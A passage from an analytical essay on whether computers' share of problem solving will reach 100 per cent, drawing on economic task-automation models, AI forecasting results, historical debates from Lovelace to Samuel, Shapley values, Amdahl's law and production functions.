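| 10 | 1,221 | 604 | 49% |
| 30 | 1,822 | 437 | 24% |
| 50 | 2,718 | 558 | 21% |
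| 100 | 7,389 | 1,478 | 20% |

The computer share levels off at 80 per cent. For the first few decades it rises every year and people lose more than half of their tasks, which looks just like the path to step 5, but after about 80 years people have as many tasks as they started with. Doubling the rates of automation and of new tasks leaves the final human share at 20 per cent, so faster progress reduces that share only if automation speeds up more than the arrival of new tasks.

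The result depends heavily on the assumption that every new task starts with people. If only a fraction q of new tasks do, the human fraction settles at qg/(g + a). With the same growth rates, people keep 10 per cent when half of the new tasks start with them, and 2 per cent when one in ten does. If every new task starts with computers, q is zero and the human fraction halves about every seven years, falling towards zero.

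New tasks used to start with people because most machines did one job, and somebody had to do a new job by hand and understand it before an engineer could build a machine for it. This was already changing when Foster wrote. In one of his examples, analyzing a single bacterial genome took 12,000 steps of about 30 seconds each, or 100 hours of computing. Nobody would have thought of giving those steps to a person. A general-purpose AI can now attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it, so the record since 1940 is a poor guide to q from now on. A new job title may also cover much old work. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model has a second outcome, in which the economy automates every task because the long-run cost of using machines is low enough compared with wages.

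### Directing and checking

The new human tasks might consist largely of managing computers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that controlling AI would make up a growing percentage of human jobs and tasks. They accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely, and that computers might one day do every task people do today. But they don't think this would make human labour superfluous, because automated tasks become cheap and people turn to whatever is still scarce.

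Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of superintelligence focus too much on intelligence and too little on power, the ability to change one's environment. Human biology has barely changed since prehistory, but people who can alter the climate are "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors because their knowledge and tools are better. AI is one more such tool, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. This is a stronger form of Grace's comparison. They concede that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the program, but they attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic system for the fast part while people control the whole.

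Narayanan and Kapoor use factory work as a precedent. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs were manual labour. Machines took over much of it, and today's factory workers monitor assembly lines, program robots, manage quality checks and deal with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Karen Levy's work on truck drivers, who secure the freight, inspect and repair the truck, talk to customers and do paperwork. Even if a computer could drive on the highway, drivers would still do most of these other tasks for years.

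They expect specification to grow along with control. Anyone who has paid another company to write software knows how much of the effort goes into saying exactly what it should do. They use "control" to mean audits before and during use, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, and automatic cut-outs like those in other dangerous machinery. They don't include having a person approve every decision, which would waste most of the benefit of automation and probably lead the person to approve decisions without checking them.

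The factory is a less reassuring precedent than it looks, because workers could move from manual work to control when the machines of the time couldn't do the mental part. Specifying and checking are mental work, which computers now do. Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples of new control methods include language models that judge whether another system's proposed action is safe. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI. Executives who did this would formally remain in charge but do little of the thinking.

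Narayanan and Kapoor expect that companies will always be tempted to remove the human steps between one AI system's task and the next, but that the market will limit this because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. Once people no longer catch errors that automatic checks miss, however, the market favours removing the human steps.

The essay may well be right about the next decade. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the symbiosis argument does not depend on when computers come to dominate problem solving, so slow change is a weak objection to it.

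### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction. They argued that in some fields chance plays such a large part that a good deal of error is "irreducible", and trained people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but this is harder to assess because tests of persuasion tend to ask people to give up little or nothing. In one of the tests they discuss, the cost was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

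To beat the best people at forecasting, AI has to outperform the superforecasters, a small group with exceptionally good records. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The best human forecasters still outperformed AI in February 2026, when the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a benchmark and projected that AI could surpass the platform's professional forecasters by the middle of 2027.

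In July the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically clear difference between AI and superforecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench, and concluded that AI had probably drawn level. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, people took the top two places in the spring. An AI won the summer contest on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Metaculus users had given an AI win that summer a 15 per cent chance.

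This does not yet refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Luck matters a lot over fifty questions. A forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that recent tournaments were more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. Metaculus questions also cover much besides geopolitics, and the prediction was mainly about teams. Most importantly, we would expect a draw if the best people were already near the limit of forecasting accuracy, so the prediction fails only if AI pulls clearly ahead.

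AI is also weaker on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These questions matter more to people making decisions. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

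The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that speed was irrelevant to most mental work, but in forecasting, enough speed seems able to make up for poorer judgement. The forecaster at Telling the Future used to doubt that AI could compete, because it lacks the intuition people gain from experience. The forecaster still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but people often rely on judgement only because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take this forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

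Speed probably also explains some of the large profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Astral Codex Ten points out that plenty of people can find a mistaken price on such a market, but it may take them hours, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The profits are therefore weaker evidence of superhuman accuracy than they appear.

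Nobody knows how much better forecasts can get than those of the best humans. Daniel Reeves thinks there is little room to improve, and cites a 2010 study he co-wrote on predicting sports results and film takings. Prediction markets, which pool the judgement of many people, beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent. If so much extra knowledge made so little difference, most of the remaining error may be chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that the gain looks small because the scale makes every gain look small. For sports, a model that knew each team's record beat one that knew only which team was at home by 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4, half as much as knowing how good the two teams were. Leagues also use salary caps and drafts to keep matches close, which makes sport unusually hard to predict. The essay puts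 the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70 per cent. If the recent trend continues, the answer should start to become clear within a year.

Even if Reeves is right and AI never becomes much more accurate than the best people, they could still lose the work to AI that is as accurate and far cheaper. The writer of Astral Codex Ten asked a system built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It put the chance at 7 per cent, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. A team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. FutureSearch's cofounder said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that Tom Liptay, a superforecaster the company employs, knows he is "not secure in his job".

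If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about specification, people like Liptay will spend more time deciding what to ask. But the most advanced systems can also write their own questions, according to a cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic. Whoever pays for a forecast still has to decide what to do about it, and the forecaster at Telling the Future suspects this may be the harder problem.

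## What counts as the computer's share of solving a problem

Step 2 of the symbiosis argument is that the computer's fraction of the problem solving is increasing, but the argument gives no unit for measuring that fraction. In the Boing Boing thread, one reader similarly complained that Urban's graph of human progress had no units. Some critics think the computer's fraction is always zero, because a computer only carries out procedures that people wrote. Joint work also may not divide into a human part and a computer part, in which case there would be no fraction to measure.

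### Whether a computer can have a share

In reply to the original comment, one reader in the thread said that "problem solving" is a human concept and that computers simply apply processes. A computer may have no notion of a problem, but its answers can still be correct, and step 2 can be about correct answers. "Effort" is more awkward because it suggests strain, and nobody knows how to compare a person's strain with a computer's. It is easier to count results that an observer can check, such as the number of problems solved.

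The objection that computers only follow instructions is much older. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She still thought it could be very useful. It could solve a formula that nobody had worked out, provided someone knew the series of operations. Lovelace calculated that eliminating nine unknowns from ten equations would take 330 repetitions of the same short group of operations, and that three cards could order all of them. The engine's share of the work therefore depends on whether we count the operations, nearly all of which it performs, or the instructions, which people supply.

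Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that she had no evidence that a machine could originate anything, but pointed out that this did not make such a machine impossible. He also doubted that people meet her standard, since nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow out of something they were taught. Machines often surprised him, usually because he had predicted their behavior carelessly. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. People who believe this will see no merit in merely working out consequences, although much of mathematics consists almost entirely of that work.

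Surprise is a weak test of who solved a problem, however, because a program can surprise people without solving anything. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones.

Ten years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel of IBM argued about the same question in the journal *Science*. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His example was a learning program that played draughts. The simplest game-playing programs score each move by a formula that gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning program periodically reviews its past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours,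 the draughts program played markedly better than the person who had programmed it. Wiener admitted that it could consider only a rigid list of factors and was clumsy in the endgame, but he thought it showed originality in its tactics and even in its weights.

Samuel had written such a program himself. He replied, in extracts from Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction, and that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that Samuel's program was by then consistently beating him. Samuel explained that it used no technique a person could not know, but that its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

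Wiener and Samuel hardly disagreed about what the program did. A person supplied the factors and the rule for adjusting the weights, and the program supplied the weights and the moves. Samuel seems to have thought that the weights were already implicit in what he had written, but this is close to the mistake Turing described. Someone who would need years to reach a conclusion does not already have it. In an argument about who does the work, years of analysis should count as work even if it is unimaginative.

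In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them, but still considered Wiener's later fears largely unjustified. It is consistent to think that a computer will do most of the work and that it has no purposes of its own.

Burck also claimed that a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how, and that teaching a machine a task takes more understanding than doing the task. He gave the example of a program that could write as well as Shakespeare. Its programmer would have to work out exactly what makes Shakespeare good and write it down as rules, which might take more talent than Shakespeare had. This claim was reasonable when people had to write the rules. A modern language model learns from an enormous collection of text, and its makers often can't say what rules it has learned. Turing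 expected something like this. He suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, and predicted that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside.

When a trained system solves a problem, its programmers, the people whose writing it learned from, and the system itself all have some claim to the credit. The programmers wrote the learning procedure, but usually could not have produced the answer. If the answer was already in the training text, the people who wrote that text deserve most of the credit. In May 2026, an AI solved a problem that had stumped experts for 80 years. The people who wrote its training text can't have supplied that solution, though they certainly supplied much of the mathematics behind it.

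Turing noticed a limit on how much a teacher can put into a machine. If the teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the number of bits of information that reach the machine can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A thousand verdicts of "right" or "wrong" carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 letters of text. A program that became an expert at some game with only this much teaching must have got nearly all of its skill from its original design and its own practice. Language models get far more from people, who have given them a large part of everything ever written.

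If credit always goes to whoever did the teaching, the mathematicians whose work is in the training text must also give theirs to their own teachers and textbooks. Samuel anticipated this argument and wrote that anyone who disagreed with him had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, accepted something like the second view. Burck reported that they thought genes program people at birth and that people's later abilities depend on how they absorb their experiences.

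The symbiosis argument is about whether people will have to go on working, so it doesn't require anyone to settle the question of free will. The programmers and writers have already done their work. Suppose a team spends 10,000 hours building a system, which then solves a million problems that would each have taken a person an hour. The team's effort comes to 36 seconds per problem. Solving more problems would reduce that figure but never to zero, so on a strict historical count computers can never contribute 100 per cent. That would make step 5 false, but for a reason that has no bearing on the work people still have to do. The relevant part of Lovelace's objection is whether computers will need new human instruction for each new kind of problem, and that can't be settled by definition.

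### Bricks and mortar

Even if a computer can have a share, the share may have no definite size. The biologist Richard Lewontin explained why in a 1974 paper on genes and environment, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, he wrote, it is fair to measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man only prepares the mortar for the other, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin argued that when causes interact to produce a single result, nobody can say how much of the result each cause produced, so it makes no sense to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

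Some work with computers splits into separate parts, so each share can be counted. If a person translates the first half of a book and a computer translates the second half, each has done half the pages. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a new method of dividing credit among AI agents on a medical task of this kind, in which three agents worked on separate subproblems and their answers were combined only afterwards. In most teams of people and computers, the shares can't be counted this way because each contribution depends on the other, as when one man mixes the mortar and another lays the bricks.

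Licklider expected that in many operations the human and computer contributions would "blend together so completely" that it would be difficult to separate them. For example, a person and a computer might both find relevant precedents for a decision, and the computer might then suggest what the person's intuition already favoured. Both would have reached the decision, and either might have reached it alone. He thought the contributions would be easier to separate in other operations.

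Conversely, a part can be useless by itself but essential to the whole. In *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 1*, Rodriguez and Pepe (2009) compared the computer to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form memories and find their way around. A hippocampus outside the body quickly becomes infected and dies, so it doesn't seem intelligent. A computer that can do nothing without its user may still be responsible for much of what the two achieve together.

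It can also be hard to tell from the finished work who did what. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a student who types every word of an essay after an AI has proposed the central thesis and restructured key paragraphs. Measured by who typed the text, the computer's share is zero. In mathematics, one short lemma may overcome the main obstacle to a theorem, as Tian and Narayanan point out in *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a review of AI-assisted work in information theory. Sometimes a person simplifies a problem enough for an AI to prove a lemma, which then lets the person finish the proof. Tian and Narayanan think a percentage split between people and AI is extremely difficult to calculate and unnecessary. Such a split has no stable meaning unless someone says what it measures, because time, length of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can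 all give different figures.

Scientists often avoid Lewontin's difficulty by asking how much of the variation in height across a population goes with variation in genes, rather than how much of one man's height comes from his genes. Lewontin warned that this is a different question, and that its answer depends on the population. Suppose all the accountants at a firm use the same spreadsheet program. Any differences between their results come from the accountants, so the program accounts for none of the variation. If the firm instead gives pencils and paper to half of a group of equally skilled accountants, the program accounts for nearly all of it, even though it is no better at arithmetic than before.

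Lewontin wanted to study the norm of reaction, a table of the result for each combination of genes and environment. A similar table for problem solving would list what people achieve alone, what computers achieve alone, and what they achieve together. We could use it to predict the effect of removing the computer or the person, but it would not give either one's share of the solution.

### One job, several shares

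Licklider's study of his own working hours is a good test case. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what one "moderately technical person" did during the time he regarded as work. He soon found that he was mostly keeping records, so he had to record less detail than he had planned. He estimated that he spent about 85 per cent of his thinking time getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, but saw the relations as soon as the graphs were finished.

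Licklider's rough record of his own work is poor evidence about technical work in general. He hoped that he was not typical but feared that he was. His figure is still useful for comparing measures. If a job used to take a person 100 hours, 85 of them spent on preparation, and a machine can now do all the preparation in one hour, the whole job takes 16 hours.

| Measure | Computer share |
|---|---|
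| Original tasks, weighted by the hours they used to take | 85% |
| Hours spent on the job now | 6% |
| Operations, if the person takes one step a second | more than 99.9999% |
| Operations, at Kurzweil's estimate for a brain | less than a millionth of 1% |
| Decisions about what the results mean | 0% |

The operations figures are based on a computer that performs a billion operations a second, or 3.6 trillion in its hour. A person who takes one deliberate step each second takes 54,000 steps in 15 hours, so the computer performs almost all the operations. If we instead count the activity of the person's brain, using Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the computer's share is close to zero. The computer's share can therefore range from almost none to almost all, depending on what counts as a human operation.

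Some of these shares don't even move in the same direction. If a faster machine does the preparation in six minutes instead of an hour, its share of the hours falls from about 6 per cent to less than 1 per cent. On that measure, step 2 is false because computers have improved. (The remaining 15 hours also limit how much time any machine can save.)

The first row depends on a job that people may no longer do, though it looks the most natural. Licklider admitted that his choice of problems depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible. Someone with a machine to do that work can take on different problems, so the figure of 85 per cent for the old job is a poor guide to the new one. People may also stop counting a task as thinking once a machine can do it. Turing compared this to peeling an onion in search of the real mind, removing each mechanical operation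 as a skin and perhaps finding nothing in the middle. If observers leave out every task that computers have taken over, the computer's share will stay at zero as long as any tasks remain to count.

### Averaging over the orders of joining

Economists have a standard way of dividing a joint result when the contributions interact. It is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953. It begins with a table like Lewontin's. Let v(S) be the result that a group S achieves. Imagine the members joining one at a time, and note how much each adds on joining. A member's Shapley value is the average of that amount over every possible order. With n members, the formula is

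φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out member i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For a person H and a computer C there are only two orders, so

φ(C) = ½ v(C) + ½ [v(H and C) − v(H)]

and the same formula with the letters exchanged gives the person's value.

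In 1,000 hours, the person could finish 10 of Licklider's jobs alone, the computer could finish none alone, and the two together could finish about 60. If the person joins first, the person adds 10 jobs and the computer adds 50. If the computer joins first, it adds none and the person adds 60. Averaged over the two orders, the person adds 35 jobs and the computer adds 25, so the computer's share of the 60 is 42 per cent.

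An average is necessary because the more obvious method, crediting each party with what would be lost without it, gives out too much credit. Without the computer, 50 fewer jobs would be done, and without the person, 60 fewer, so the two would get credit for 110 jobs when only 60 were done. *The Shapley Value*, a set of slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham for a game theory course, takes the extreme case in which every member is essential. Removing any one member would then lose the whole result, so it is impossible to credit all of them with what they add.

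This particular average is also well justified. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole result, interchangeable members get equal credit, a member who never changes any outcome gets none, and a member's credit in two combined games is the sum of their credit in each.

A participant's Shapley value can be out of proportion to its size. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two of them have a majority, so all three get equal shares. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), a team of AI models rarely chose one small model to produce the final answer to a coding task. That model still earned a relatively high Shapley value because it helped to judge the other models' plans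 and added to a shared memory, work that a count of final answers would have missed.

The Shapley value is probably the fairest single number for a computer's share, but it is a bad test of step 5. Suppose a person alone solves 10 problems, the computer alone solves 90, and the two together also solve 90. The person adds 10 if they join first and nothing if they join second. Their Shapley value is the average, 5, although the computer would solve just as many problems alone. They get credit for what they could have done without the computer. This may be a sensible way to divide a prize, but it means the computer's share can't reach 100 per cent as long as people can solve any of the problems unaided.

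The value also depends on what counts as a member. Suppose we treat the computer as two members, a program and its training data, and neither is any use without the other. The person now adds 10 in four of the six possible orders and nothing in the other two, so their value rises from 5 to 6.7. With nine essential parts instead of two, it rises to 9, although the number of problems solved hasn't changed. The formula therefore can't settle the old dispute about programmers and their machines, because its result depends on how we list the members.

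### Taking the people away

To find out whether computers contribute all the effort, it is simpler to remove the people and see what happens. The marginal human contribution is

M = v(people and computers) − v(computers alone)

with the same problems, computers and time limit on both sides. If M is zero, computers can do everything that the team can do. If it is negative, people are making the result worse, as happened with the inspector who overruled the computer ten times.

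A rising computer share says little about M. In each row of this table, a person working alone solves 10 problems.

| Computer alone | Together | Computer's Shapley share | Marginal human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 42% | 60 |
| 40 | 120 | 63% | 80 |
| 90 | 90 | 94% | 0 |
| 90 | 85 | 97% | −5 |

Between the first row and the second, the computer's share rises by half, but the number of problems that would go unsolved without the person also rises by a third, from 60 to 80. In the last row, the person does harm and still gets 3 per cent of the credit. The computer's share rises steadily through all four rows, so the shares alone don't show where the person stops being useful.

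M also depends on what the two sides know, not only on how good they are. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the same quantity with the roles reversed, as the value an AI adds to the information a person already has. An AI that would help a layperson may add almost nothing to what an expert knows, and a better AI does not always add more. The same should hold for what people add to a computer. A specialist who has read the same medical literature as the computer may add less to a diagnosis than the patient, who knows where it hurts.

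Testing step 5 requires removing all the people at once. If two inspectors would each catch the same error, removing either one alone doesn't change the result, and a company might wrongly conclude that it needs neither. If cost matters, the result must include it, because computers might match the team's answers only by using a hundred times as much electricity. A person who corrects four answers and spoils four others has an M of zero, but could become useful by learning when not to intervene.

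Even a careful measurement of M leaves out the people who built the computers and wrote the training text, because their work is counted as part of "computers alone". It also doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a record of contributions can't determine who should answer for the harm when a judgment shaped by AI goes wrong, because responsibility depends on the obligations and norms of the setting. For example, a doctor who signs a computer's diagnosis may add nothing to its accuracy but still be the person the patient can sue.

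The largest omission is the choice of problem. If the test begins after someone has stated the problem, that person gets no credit, however difficult the problem was to find. This omission is serious in research, where finding a good question can be most of the achievement. Licklider quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that the question is not "What is the answer?" but "What is the question?", and one of Licklider's main aims was to involve computers in formulating problems as well as solving them.

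Tian and Narayanan use a scale that helps show at what stage of research a test begins. At the lowest level, people give the AI a specific theorem to prove or conjecture to settle. At the next, they give it a broad aim, and it proposes a subproblem or a reformulation that changes the direction of the research. At the highest, they name only a general field, and the AI finds a question and explains why it is new and important. Tian and Narayanan wrote in October 2026 that AI was most directly changing how problems are solved, and that it was unclear whether its influence would extend substantially to how they are formulated.

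A computer could therefore bring M to zero on every problem that people give it and still depend on people to supply them. A test that began before anyone had chosen a question would capture that dependence, but it would be harder to score because somebody would have to judge whether the computer's questions were worth answering.

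## Whether a rising share must reach 100 per cent

Suppose computers did 50 per cent of the tasks in a field in year 0 and 75 per cent in year 5. One observer thinks the share is heading for 100 per cent and that the gap halves every five years. Another thinks the share is heading for 90 per cent and that the gap, which shrank from 40 points to 15 in those five years, will keep shrinking by the same proportion.

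| Year | Share if heading for 100% | Share if heading for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| 5 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| 20 | 96.9% | 89.2% |
| 30 | 99.2% | 89.9% |

For the first five years, the curves differ by less than one percentage point, and the one that will end lower is slightly higher. After ten years they differ by three points, which a different way of counting tasks could easily produce. A straight line also fits the first two observations and reaches 100 per cent in year 10.

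Computers' share of the tasks may level off below 100 per cent, approach it for ever, or reach it at some date, and early growth looks much the same in each case. On the curve that approaches 100 per cent without reaching it, people still do 0.8 per cent of the tasks in year 30, and they always have some left to do. Rounding that 0.8 per cent down to zero would be a mistake if all the other tasks depend on those few.

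### How a small remainder limits the whole

Licklider's record of his working hours gives a simple example. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a computer can speed up 85 of them but not the other 15. If the computer does its part s times as fast as the person did, then

speed-up of the whole job = 100 / (15 + 85/s)

If the computer is ten times as fast as the person, the job goes 4.3 times as fast. The speed-up rises to 6.3 times with a computer a hundred times as fast as the person, and to 6.6 times with one a thousand times as fast. The job always takes at least 15 hours, so the speed-up stays below 1/0.15, or about 6.7. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine would bring limited gains for the same reason.

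The limit depends only on the size of the remainder. It is 20 if the remainder is 5 per cent of the work, 100 if it is 1 per cent, and 1,000 if it is 0.1 per cent. With no remainder there is no limit, so the step from 99 to 100 per cent can matter more than all the progress before it, even though it hardly shows on a graph of the computer share.

The slow step doesn't have to be a human one. Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, doubted that AI would improve itself explosively, because even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. He may be right, but such shortages would slow computers down without making them need a person's help with the thinking. The bottlenecks that matter to the symbiosis argument are steps that only people can do and that limit the whole result.

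Some of these steps may be the rare cases that Licklider left to people, and such cases can add up. Suppose a thousand different things can go wrong with a job, each independently and with a chance of one in ten thousand. At least one of them will then go wrong in about 9.5 per cent of jobs, and a computer that does every ordinary job perfectly will still need help with those.

Those jobs may also be the longest. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews in organisations, points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. Suppose 95 routine cases take a person an hour each and 5 unusual ones take ten hours each, 145 hours in all. A computer that does all the routine cases handles 95 per cent of the cases but only 66 per cent of the work.

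Rare cases were a more serious barrier in 1960 than they are now. The computers Licklider knew stopped when something unforeseen happened, until someone extended the program. A general-purpose AI can at least attempt an unfamiliar case, and engineers can train it on the cases that people handle. The share left to people should therefore shrink, though perhaps slowly, since rare cases provide few examples. A person or a system must also identify a case as unusual before passing it on.

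### More computing for less of the income

Amdahl's law deals with work that a computer can't speed up at all. Economists often use a more flexible formula, in which computers can replace people to a greater or lesser degree. Let C be the computer input, H the human input and Y the output. If the two inputs have equal weight,

Y = (½C^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, meaning that production requires both, and substitutes if σ is above 1, meaning that either can replace the other. Economists call the formula a constant-elasticity production function because σ does not change with C or H.

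Now keep H at 1 and let C grow. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

Y = 2C/(C + 1)

which stays below 2 however large C gets. With an elasticity of 2, it becomes

Y = (√C + 1)²/4

which has no limit. In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. The computer income share, meaning the fraction of all income that pays for computers, is then C^ρ/(C^ρ + 1).

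| C | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Computer income share, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 2 | Computer income share, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 4.3 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 30 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.1% | 266 | 97% |

Computers can do a thousand times as much and still account for a smaller share of spending if their price falls faster than their quantity rises. With an elasticity of 0.5, raising C from 1 to 100 cuts the price of a unit of computing, relative to a unit of human work, by a factor of 10,000. Spending on computers therefore falls to a hundredth of its previous level relative to spending on people. With an elasticity of 2, the relative price falls only tenfold, so spending on computers grows tenfold relative to spending on people.

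The income share therefore measures scarcity more than importance. With an elasticity of 0.5 and C at 1,000, computers' share of income is almost zero, yet output would be zero without them, as it would be without people. With an elasticity of 2, the same computers produce 250 alone and 266 with a person, so the person adds 16, or 6 per cent of the total.

Computers have recently followed the pattern for complements. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Over roughly the last fifty years, the number of transistors on a chip has grown 50-million-fold. Measured by income, step 2 of the symbiosis argument has therefore been false since about 2000. The income figures come from official data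 published in 2024, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI.

If computers were instead becoming good substitutes for everything else, the signs should eventually appear in economic statistics. Nordhaus (2015) looked for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. He defined a singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because of computing and AI, and he thought the key question was how well information could substitute for conventional inputs. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive every year. Capital's share of income rises slowly, and growth accelerates even though innovation does not.

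Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and the data contradicted four. For example, productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing down. He also tested whether capital's share of income was heading for 100 per cent. He concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this to mean that it will not happen before 2100.

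These tests are better evidence about the past than about the next few decades. With an elasticity of 1.25 and equal weights, a hundredfold increase in C raises the computer income share only from 50 to 72 per cent, so an economy could be on the path to a singularity for a long time before this was clear in the statistics. The elasticity may also change, since people and computers were complements partly because computers could do few of the things that people did.

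### When computers keep taking over tasks

The formula above has a fixed boundary between C and H, so computers improve at their own work but never take over any of people's work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones let the boundary move. In their model, output depends on many tasks that are complements. People do some of them and capital, which includes machines and computers, does the rest. Automation moves a task from people to capital.

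This sets up a race. When capital takes over another task, its share of income tends to rise. When capital becomes more plentiful, the tasks it already does become cheaper, and its share tends to fall. With an elasticity of 0.5, one unit of human work, and computers as the only capital, their model gives

Y = 1 / (b²/C + (1 − b)²)

where b is the fraction of tasks that computers do. In the table, computing grows a hundredfold from each row to the next, while the human fraction of tasks shrinks fivefold at first and tenfold after that.

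| Tasks computers do | C | Output | Computer income share | Output without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 55 | 45% | 0 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 5,050 | 49% | 0 |
| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 500,500 | 50% | 0 |

The computer share of tasks approaches 100 per cent, but computers earn only about half the income, and without people they would produce nothing. People can keep up because they all move into the few tasks that remain. When they do 1 per cent of the tasks, each of those tasks gets fifty times as much human work as when they did half. *GATE* (2025), another economic model of AI, includes a case in which people cannot move to new tasks, and the remaining human tasks then hold back growth more.

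In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, capital takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the share of tasks automated approaches 100 per cent. Capital's share of income, however, rises to about one-third and stays there, while people earn the other two-thirds for doing an ever-smaller fraction of the tasks. This result depends on the assumption that machines don't otherwise improve, and if automation is fast enough compared with investment, capital's share of income can also approach 100 per cent.

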